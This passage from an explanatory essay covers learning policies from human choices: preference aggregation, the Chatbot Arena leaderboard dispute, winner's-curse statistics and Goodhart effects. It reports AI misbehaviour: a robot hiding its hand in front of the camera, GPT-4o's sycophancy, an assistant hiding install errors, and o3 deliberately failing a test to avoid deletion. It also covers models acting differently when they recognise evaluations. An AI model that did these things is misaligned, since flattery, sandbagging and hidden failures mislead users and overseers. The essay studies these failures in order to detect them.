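The most direct remedy is to breed a separate population for each group, so the 55 passengers could have Brisk and the 45 Steady. This works for private cars but not for a bus that everyone shares. Separate populations also divide the votes, so each one learns more slowly. If two groups of equal size had rated separate populations in DarwinTunes, each population would have had half as many ratings. A program could reduce this slowdown by learning from everyone's choices first and separating the groups later, much as Lee and colleagues' exoskeleton learned from earlier wearers before it adapted to a new one. Someone also has to identify the groups, which may not match obvious categories such as age.

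Where separation is impractical, the model can at least keep the disagreement visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed reward models that predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. One version gives each option an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that people will choose A over B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. Another version assigns a probability to each of several possible scores.

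Designers can use the range of scores to avoid options that some people strongly dislike. Suppose Brisk has an average score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2, while Steady has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Brisk has the higher average, but the worst 1% of its scores are below −3.65, compared with −0.36 for Steady. A program that ranks policies by this 1% cutoff would choose Steady.

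Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a set of human judgements of chatbot responses. For half the comparisons, people had been asked to choose the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The models had no information about which instruction applied. The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

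| Reward model | Judgements used for training | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the worst 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

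Compared with the standard model trained on both kinds of judgement, the cautious score nearly halved the error rate but lowered agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points. Predicting a range helped only when the researchers also used its lower end. The version with averages and standard deviations showed the same pattern, but its error rate fell less, to 20.3%.

The experiment mixed two instructions, not two groups of people, and it tested reward models instead of chatbots trained with them. Careless answers can widen the range as much as real disagreement can. Showing people the same pairs twice would help to tell the two apart. The cautious score is a value judgement, because it gives the most weight to whoever objects most.

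Such value judgements are hard to avoid. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a rule for collective decisions. Designers can instead choose a rule openly and publish it. Four reasonable rules divide evenly over the 100 passengers:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Most first places | Brisk, with 55 |
| Beats every rival head to head | Brisk, by 55 to 45 each time |
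| Highest average share of wins (Borda) | Steady, with 72.5% |
| Fewest last places | Steady, with none |

The two middle rules need only anonymous comparisons, if each pair gets enough votes. The others require knowing each person's favourite or least favourite policy. If preferences run in a cycle, there may be no head-to-head winner, so that rule needs a fallback, such as the Smith set used by Busa-Fekete and colleagues. I would choose the policy with the fewest last places for a shared bus, where a frightening ride is worse than a dull one, and the policy with the most first places for something people can easily decline to use.

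### Public voting on language models

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, applies public selection to language models on a large scale. Anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and vote for the better response or declare a tie. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and publishes a ranking. It only compares models and does not breed new ones, which developers make by their own methods.

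*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rules of this contest favoured a few large companies. It examines data on two million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Because every score depends partly on luck, the highest of 27 scores will tend to overstate how good that version is.

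They also found that the site showed some models more often than others. On some days, up to 34% of the votes involved a model from OpenAI or Google, about ten times the highest share for developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. Over the whole period, OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Developers can use this data to adapt their models to the voters' preferences. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test based on arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have given better answers, learned what the voters like, or both.

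The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models contained only 47. Singh and colleagues warn that such removals can make Bradley–Terry scores unreliable. The driving example shows one way this can happen, since removing Slow was enough to change the winner.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently, limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, retire open and closed models at equal rates, show models more fairly, and list all removals. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their complaint began when they noticed the site showing one of their own models less often than its competitors. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, but it does not affect the vote counts.

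In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (later renamed Arena) said it planned improvements but disputed several of the critics' claims. Singh and colleagues had submitted identical copies of a model and received different scores. LMArena replied that scores such as 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18 to 22) have overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may submit as many public and private versions as the site has capacity for.

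The point about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise is why it helps to submit many versions and keep the best score. Two identical models, for example, scored 15 points apart. Giving everyone the same unlimited allowance is not a full answer either, since a company that can afford to build 27 versions gains more from it than a university group with one.

LMArena's policy, updated on 8 September 2025, makes some of the rules clearer. It limits the leaderboard to generally available models, and a public changelog records every change in method from that month on. The listing rule should prevent a developer from taking credit for a version that nobody else can use, but it does not by itself stop a developer from testing many versions privately and releasing the one with the best score.

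A public site for breeding policies could adopt most of the recommendations by showing clips equally often, keeping every score and announcing which policies it removes. But it could not limit versions to three, because breeding depends on trying many. It would need to retest its winners with new voters, as in DarwinTunes, where people rated old and new loops without being told which was which.

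## What people's choices fail to reveal

Winning policies need retesting because they usually turn out worse than they looked, even when nobody cheats and the user judges every clip carefully. The user can only choose the policy that looks best, and a policy can look best partly through luck.

### Why winners disappoint

Suppose she watches one clip from each of 15 driving policies. How good a policy looks is then

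apparent quality = true quality + error,

where the error covers everything that flatters or harms the policy in that one clip, such as unusually light traffic. Assume that true quality and error are independent, that both follow bell curves, and that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so apparent quality has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

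How far above average is the best of 15 likely to look? Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for such questions, and *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers a shortcut. The largest of n draws from a standard bell curve averages about

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴,

which is 1.74 for n = 15. The best-looking policy therefore appears to be 1.74 × √2, or about 2.46, above average.

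Its true quality is only half that. Two parts with the same spread add up to 2.46, and on average each contributes the same amount, so the policy is really 1.23 above average and the rest was luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the rule for unequal spreads, which is simplest when both averages are 0:

expected true quality = apparent quality × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(error)].

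For smaller panels, a University of Washington table puts the expected maximum at 1.029 for four draws and 1.485 for nine. The gap between appearance and truth grows with the panel:

| Policies on the panel | How good the winner looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 2.46 | 1.23 |

Animal breeders know this result as the breeder's equation, R = h² × S. *Adaptation potential of the copepod Eurytemora affinis*, a paper on a small crustacean, defines S as the difference between the selected parents and the population average, h² as the heritability, and R as the response, or the change in the next generation. Here S is 2.46. Heritability is the share of the variation in appearance that parents pass on. It is one half here because children inherit the policy's parameters but not the light traffic. R is therefore 1.23, assuming that mutation does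 no harm on average. Someone who tracked apparent quality with the Price equation would record a gain of 2.46 from selection and a loss of 1.23 in transmission, even though the program had copied the parent perfectly.

Watching each policy more than once reduces the error. With four clips of each, or 60 in total, the error variance falls to a quarter and the heritability rises to 0.8, so the winner looks 1.95 above average and is really 1.56 above. If the user instead watched one clip of each of 60 policies, the winner would look 3.28 above average and really be 1.64 above. In this example, more candidates bring slightly faster progress, while more clips per candidate give her a more accurate estimate of how good the winner is. She could sensibly try more candidates early in a session and watch more clips of each at the end.

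*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same disappointment in business decisions, where people choose the project with the highest estimated value. It occurs even when the options are equally good, because the best-looking of three identical options will appear, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The paper proposes correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means multiplying each one by its heritability.

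If every policy has had one clip, this correction halves all the estimates but leaves their order unchanged, so the user has a more realistic expectation of the same winner. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which calls the problem regressional Goodhart, also notes that the correction adds no information about the candidates. The correction can change the choice when some policies have had more clips than others. A policy that looked 2.0 above average in one clip has an expected quality of 1.0, while one that averaged 1.5 over four clips has an expected quality of 1.2 and is the better choice.

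### Traits that rise unseen

Selection also changes traits that the user never sees. Suppose all the clips show daytime driving, and policies differ in how much they drift out of lane at night. If drifting has a correlation of 0.3 with apparent quality, the winner's expected drift is 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.52 standard deviations above average. This correlation is weak, since apparent quality accounts for only 9% of the variation in drifting. But after a single choice by the user, the winner's children would on average drift more than about 70% of the original population.

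If drifting had a correlation of 0.3 with true quality instead of appearance, the rise would be smaller, at 0.3 × 1.23, or 0.37. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses this rule, multiplying the response in the selected trait by the genetic correlation. The larger figure applies when the hidden trait is correlated with looking good, whether or not the policy is good.

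Selection can also bring improvements that people don't see. According to *Genetic improvement of hip-extended scores in 3 breeds of guide dogs*, breeding from dogs with better scores on one hip examination should also improve results on another. But even with measurements of both traits, two statistical methods gave estimates of the genetic correlation that differed by a factor of about three. Someone breeding policies can't estimate a correlation with a trait that nobody has measured.

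All these figures assume bell curves, straight-line relationships, a user who always picks the best-looking clip, and parameters that pass unchanged to the children. The calculation for true quality also assumes that the error is independent of the policy's true quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines what happens without that last assumption. With bell curves, higher apparent quality still goes with higher true quality as long as true quality varies more than the error. When the error varies more, the relationship can reverse. If true quality has a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra unit of apparent quality lowers expected true quality by a quarter of a unit. This could happen if the worst policies were also by far the best at hiding their faults.

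Errors that come from the policy itself are more serious than those that come from luck. If a policy looked good because of lucky traffic, the luck disappears in the next generation and the user can see that the children are disappointing. But if it looks better than it is because of something it does, its children will do the same thing and look just as good, so she has no sign of the mistake.

### A hand in front of the camera

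OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues trained to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't tell the difference because they saw a flat picture from one angle.

The robot could mislead the evaluators without any concept of deception. They approved whether it grasped the object or only positioned its hand to look that way in the picture, and the second was easier. Asking them again would not have helped, because they would probably have given the same answer each time. A researcher who measured only their consistency would have concluded that they were excellent judges.

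The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. A second camera or a contact sensor in the fingers might also have worked. These fixes are all simple, but nobody could have known to make them before noticing that the hand was empty.

### An update that users liked

Language models provide a much larger example. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

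The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

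Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new model while others kept the old one. In effect, the users served as judges of two candidates, and the new model did well. The company's automatic evaluations also looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test and evaluation results and released it.

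The A/B test was a poor check because it and the training signal both relied heavily on whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would score well on both. A useful check would have measured something else, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a month later.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The company made several changes at once, so the case can't show that the buttons alone caused the flattery. It does show that users in a trial can approve of a model with a serious fault, which is a risk for anyone who evolves policies by public vote.

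OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good, add a test for sycophancy, and give more weight to hands-on testing. The testers' remarks were vague, but testers could react to anything they noticed, while each measurement covered only what somebody had planned to measure.

### Raters who see part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of such failures. In their model, the rater sees only an observation of each run, such as a clip or a log. She values it at the average value of the runs she believes could have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her choices between two observations then follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model is fitted to her choices without accounting for her partial view and her beliefs, it learns how good the runs look to her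 rather than how good they are.

In one example, an assistant installs software and the user reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. If the log contains no message about a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant failed to install it and hid the error or never tried to install it.

Suppose an openly reported failure is worth −5 to her, no attempt is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because she will lose time discovering it. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that silence means a hidden failure, she values a silent log at 0.25 × −8 = −2. She prefers that to an error message at −5, so the assistant learns to hide errors. She would prefer the error message only if she put the chance above 62.5%. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

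Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the user suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to write long, detailed logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends his weekly meeting proving how much work he did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

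They call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. In the second, *overjustification*, a policy accepts a worse result to stop the rater from underestimating it. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures. The proof compares that policy with a truly best one that looks worse, and assumes that a given run always produces the same observation.

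The main step is short. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. With E⁺ for the average overestimate and E⁻ for the average underestimate,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs than the truly best one but a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This can happen only if E⁺ is larger (deceptive inflation) or E⁻ is smaller (overjustification). This step doesn't depend on a reward model, so it also applies to a user who breeds directly from the policy that looks best to her on average.

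Lang and colleagues tested whether a program could correct for what a rater can't see, using a simulated rater whose beliefs the program knew exactly. Standard training failed in all four of their test cases, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the rater's answers in that case did not contain enough information to identify the best policy. For instance, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the rater's choices can't reveal whether she minds the hiding when nothing goes wrong.

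Real raters would be harder to correct for, since nobody knows their beliefs exactly and they don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. But Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about a rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values, provided the answers contain enough information. They also suggest mixing many judgements of partial observations with a few judgements of complete ones, which take more work. For the motorway driver, somebody could occasionally examine a full hour of driving with the sensor readings and compare the verdict with one based on the usual one-minute clip.

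### Reasons, strength and missing options

Even if the user sees everything, her choices can leave her reasons unclear. Her three choices on the motorway fitted two rules, one based on the gap in seconds and the other on the slowest car with a gap above 60 metres. A written reason such as "I don't like being close to the lorry" would favour the first rule. Hazra and colleagues collected similar information with tick boxes, but in a written reason the user can describe a fault that no box covers.

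People can be wrong about why they chose something. Someone comparing clips of two cars may mention the gap to a lorry because she noticed it, when she was reacting to the braking. A program should therefore treat her reason as a hypothesis and test it. It could show her two cars that leave the same gap but brake differently, then two that brake alike but leave different gaps. If her reason doesn't predict her choices, the choices are the better guide for selecting the next parent, though her reason may still point to a concern that no clip has tested.

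A click also doesn't show how much the difference matters to her. Repeating the question only partly helps, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates value from how consistently she chooses. She might choose a blue car over a grey one every time and hardly care, yet choose the safer of two cars only 55% of the time because the danger is hard to see. Colour would then look far more important than safety. It is better to ask how much she would give up for the safer car, for example in extra minutes of travel.

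Comparisons also can't show whether any candidate is good enough. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that even unlimited comparisons, with everything visible, determine the values of runs only up to an added constant, so adding 100 to every value would leave the choices unchanged. A user who finds all 15 policies frightening still picks the least frightening, and the program records a winner. A "none of these" button fixes this, as does including a familiar standard on the panel, such as a recording of her own driving.

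A person choosing between driving policies with buttons can't give her opinion of a policy the program never generated. If none of the candidates changes lanes, her choices don't show whether she wants the car to change lanes. But she could write that she is tired of sitting behind lorries, and a designer could then add a lane-changing parameter.

### Situations that never come up

The clips a user watches also leave out most of the situations a policy will encounter. If a car fails on one drive in 100, ten random clips have a 90% chance of containing no failure. The user would need to watch about 300 clips to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

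An adversarial rollout reduces that number by using a second program to vary the traffic, weather and road until it finds a situation that the policy handles badly. The user watches that clip, which is a much better use of her time than watching random ones when failures are rare. But the worst of many clips makes a policy look worse than it is, just as the best of many policies looks better than it is. If the program searches 1,000 situations for one policy and ten for another, the first will probably look worse for that reason alone. Every candidate should get a search of equal length, and the user should know how common the situation is on real roads.

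The program should also keep some situations out of selection. If the user breeds 20 generations on the same stretch of road, good driving there may not carry over to other roads, so she should judge the finalists on roads that no ancestor has driven. Once she uses the results to choose parents, those roads have become part of selection, so she needs new ones for each final check.

Hidden tests work less well if a policy can recognise that it is being tested. A Mario network with 15 inputs can hardly do this, but some language models can, and some behave differently as a result. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test in 2025 that included a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed. The note was contrived, and the example shows a model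 reacting to the supposed consequences of a test rather than to being tested.

An experiment by Anthropic is more direct. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's 2026 report on that model, in which researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising an evaluation, and certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common. Because the researchers intervened on the recognition itself, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation. Anthropic had already held back the full results of one set of tests in its report on an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. As Willison quotes that report, the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative.

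Looking for remarks about being tested is not a reliable safeguard. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched the internal activity of six open-weight models for a direction that separated test prompts from ordinary conversation prompts. At each model's best layer, the test prompt scored as more test-like than the conversation prompt in over 70% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Yet a language model used to check the answers detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. A prompt's score was also almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test.

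The test prompts differed from the conversations in subject and style, so Heidari and colleagues may have partly detected that difference. They also did not measure whether the models behaved better when they recognised a test. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one, but it is not evidence of misconduct.

Human selection can breed agents that behave well only when a situation looks like a test. Viewers who see only tests will choose these agents as often as ones that behave well everywhere. Clips from real use, taken with the users' permission, would distinguish the two better than invented scenarios. Adversarial rollouts need particular care because a bizarre situation may make it obvious that the agent is being tested.

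### Is there a fixed preference to find?

In the cases so far, the user has had a settled preference that the program fails to learn. Christiano and colleagues define preferences as *generated by* a reward function if people always prefer the clip with the higher total reward. They use this definition to measure success on tasks where the true reward is known, and accept that they can only judge results on other tasks by eye. Lang and colleagues also assume one rater whose values stay the same.

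The Luce rule makes the stronger assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the panel. This can fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a passenger picks Brisk and Steady equally often, and the program then adds a near-copy of Brisk. By the Luce rule, each of the three should win a third of the time, so she would pick a brisk car two times in three. She probably still wants a brisk car only half the time, and picks between the two brisk cars at random. Steady then wins 50% of the choices and each brisk car 25%, so a program that uses the rule will estimate that she likes Steady twice as much as Brisk.

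Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular, which cannot happen under the Luce rule. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed this with consumer products in 1982. When they added a decoy that was clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than its rival, more people chose the first product. On a panel of policies, a good candidate might benefit in the same way from appearing next to a slightly worse sibling.

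The decoy effect may not be large for video clips, however. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it typically disappeared when people saw or experienced even one of the products' qualities instead of reading a number for it. A designer can test for the effect by asking some users to choose between two policies and others to choose with a third on the screen. If the third policy changes the odds of users choosing one of the original two over the other, comparing pairs is safer than picking from a large panel, although each choice between two clips gives the program less information.

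People also revise what they are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, and found that grading led them to change those criteria. Picbreeder's lineages passed through faces and frogs on the way to cars, but this is weaker evidence because different people may have made the choices at each stage.

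Asking the same question more than once can help distinguish a change of mind from carelessness. If a user's answers are stable within each session but reverse between sessions, her standards have probably changed.

### When changing one's mind is an advantage

Woolley and Stanley expect people's criteria to shift, so they would not see such a reversal as a fault. A passenger who has never been driven by a computer can't know in advance whether she will find a 90-metre gap relaxing or absurd. If she asks for long gaps, tries them, and then prefers shorter ones, she has learned something about herself that the designer could not have found out from a questionnaire beforehand, and a program that held her to her first answers would serve her worse.

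Some inconsistencies in people's choices are not noise, because people can change their minds for good reasons. This favours direct selection over a reward model that keeps old answers for ever. But people can also change their minds for poor reasons. After an hour of jerky cars, a mediocre one may seem calm. A tired user may accept whatever has become familiar. Candidates that can talk may also persuade the user. For example, a chatbot that flatters people could lead them to expect flattery and to rate a franker chatbot lower.

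The program can test her change of mind fairly by showing her, on another day, an early favourite policy beside the final one in new situations, without telling her which is which. It should also show her anything the original clips left out, such as night driving or the sensor readings. If she still prefers the later policy, the change was probably an improvement by her own standards.
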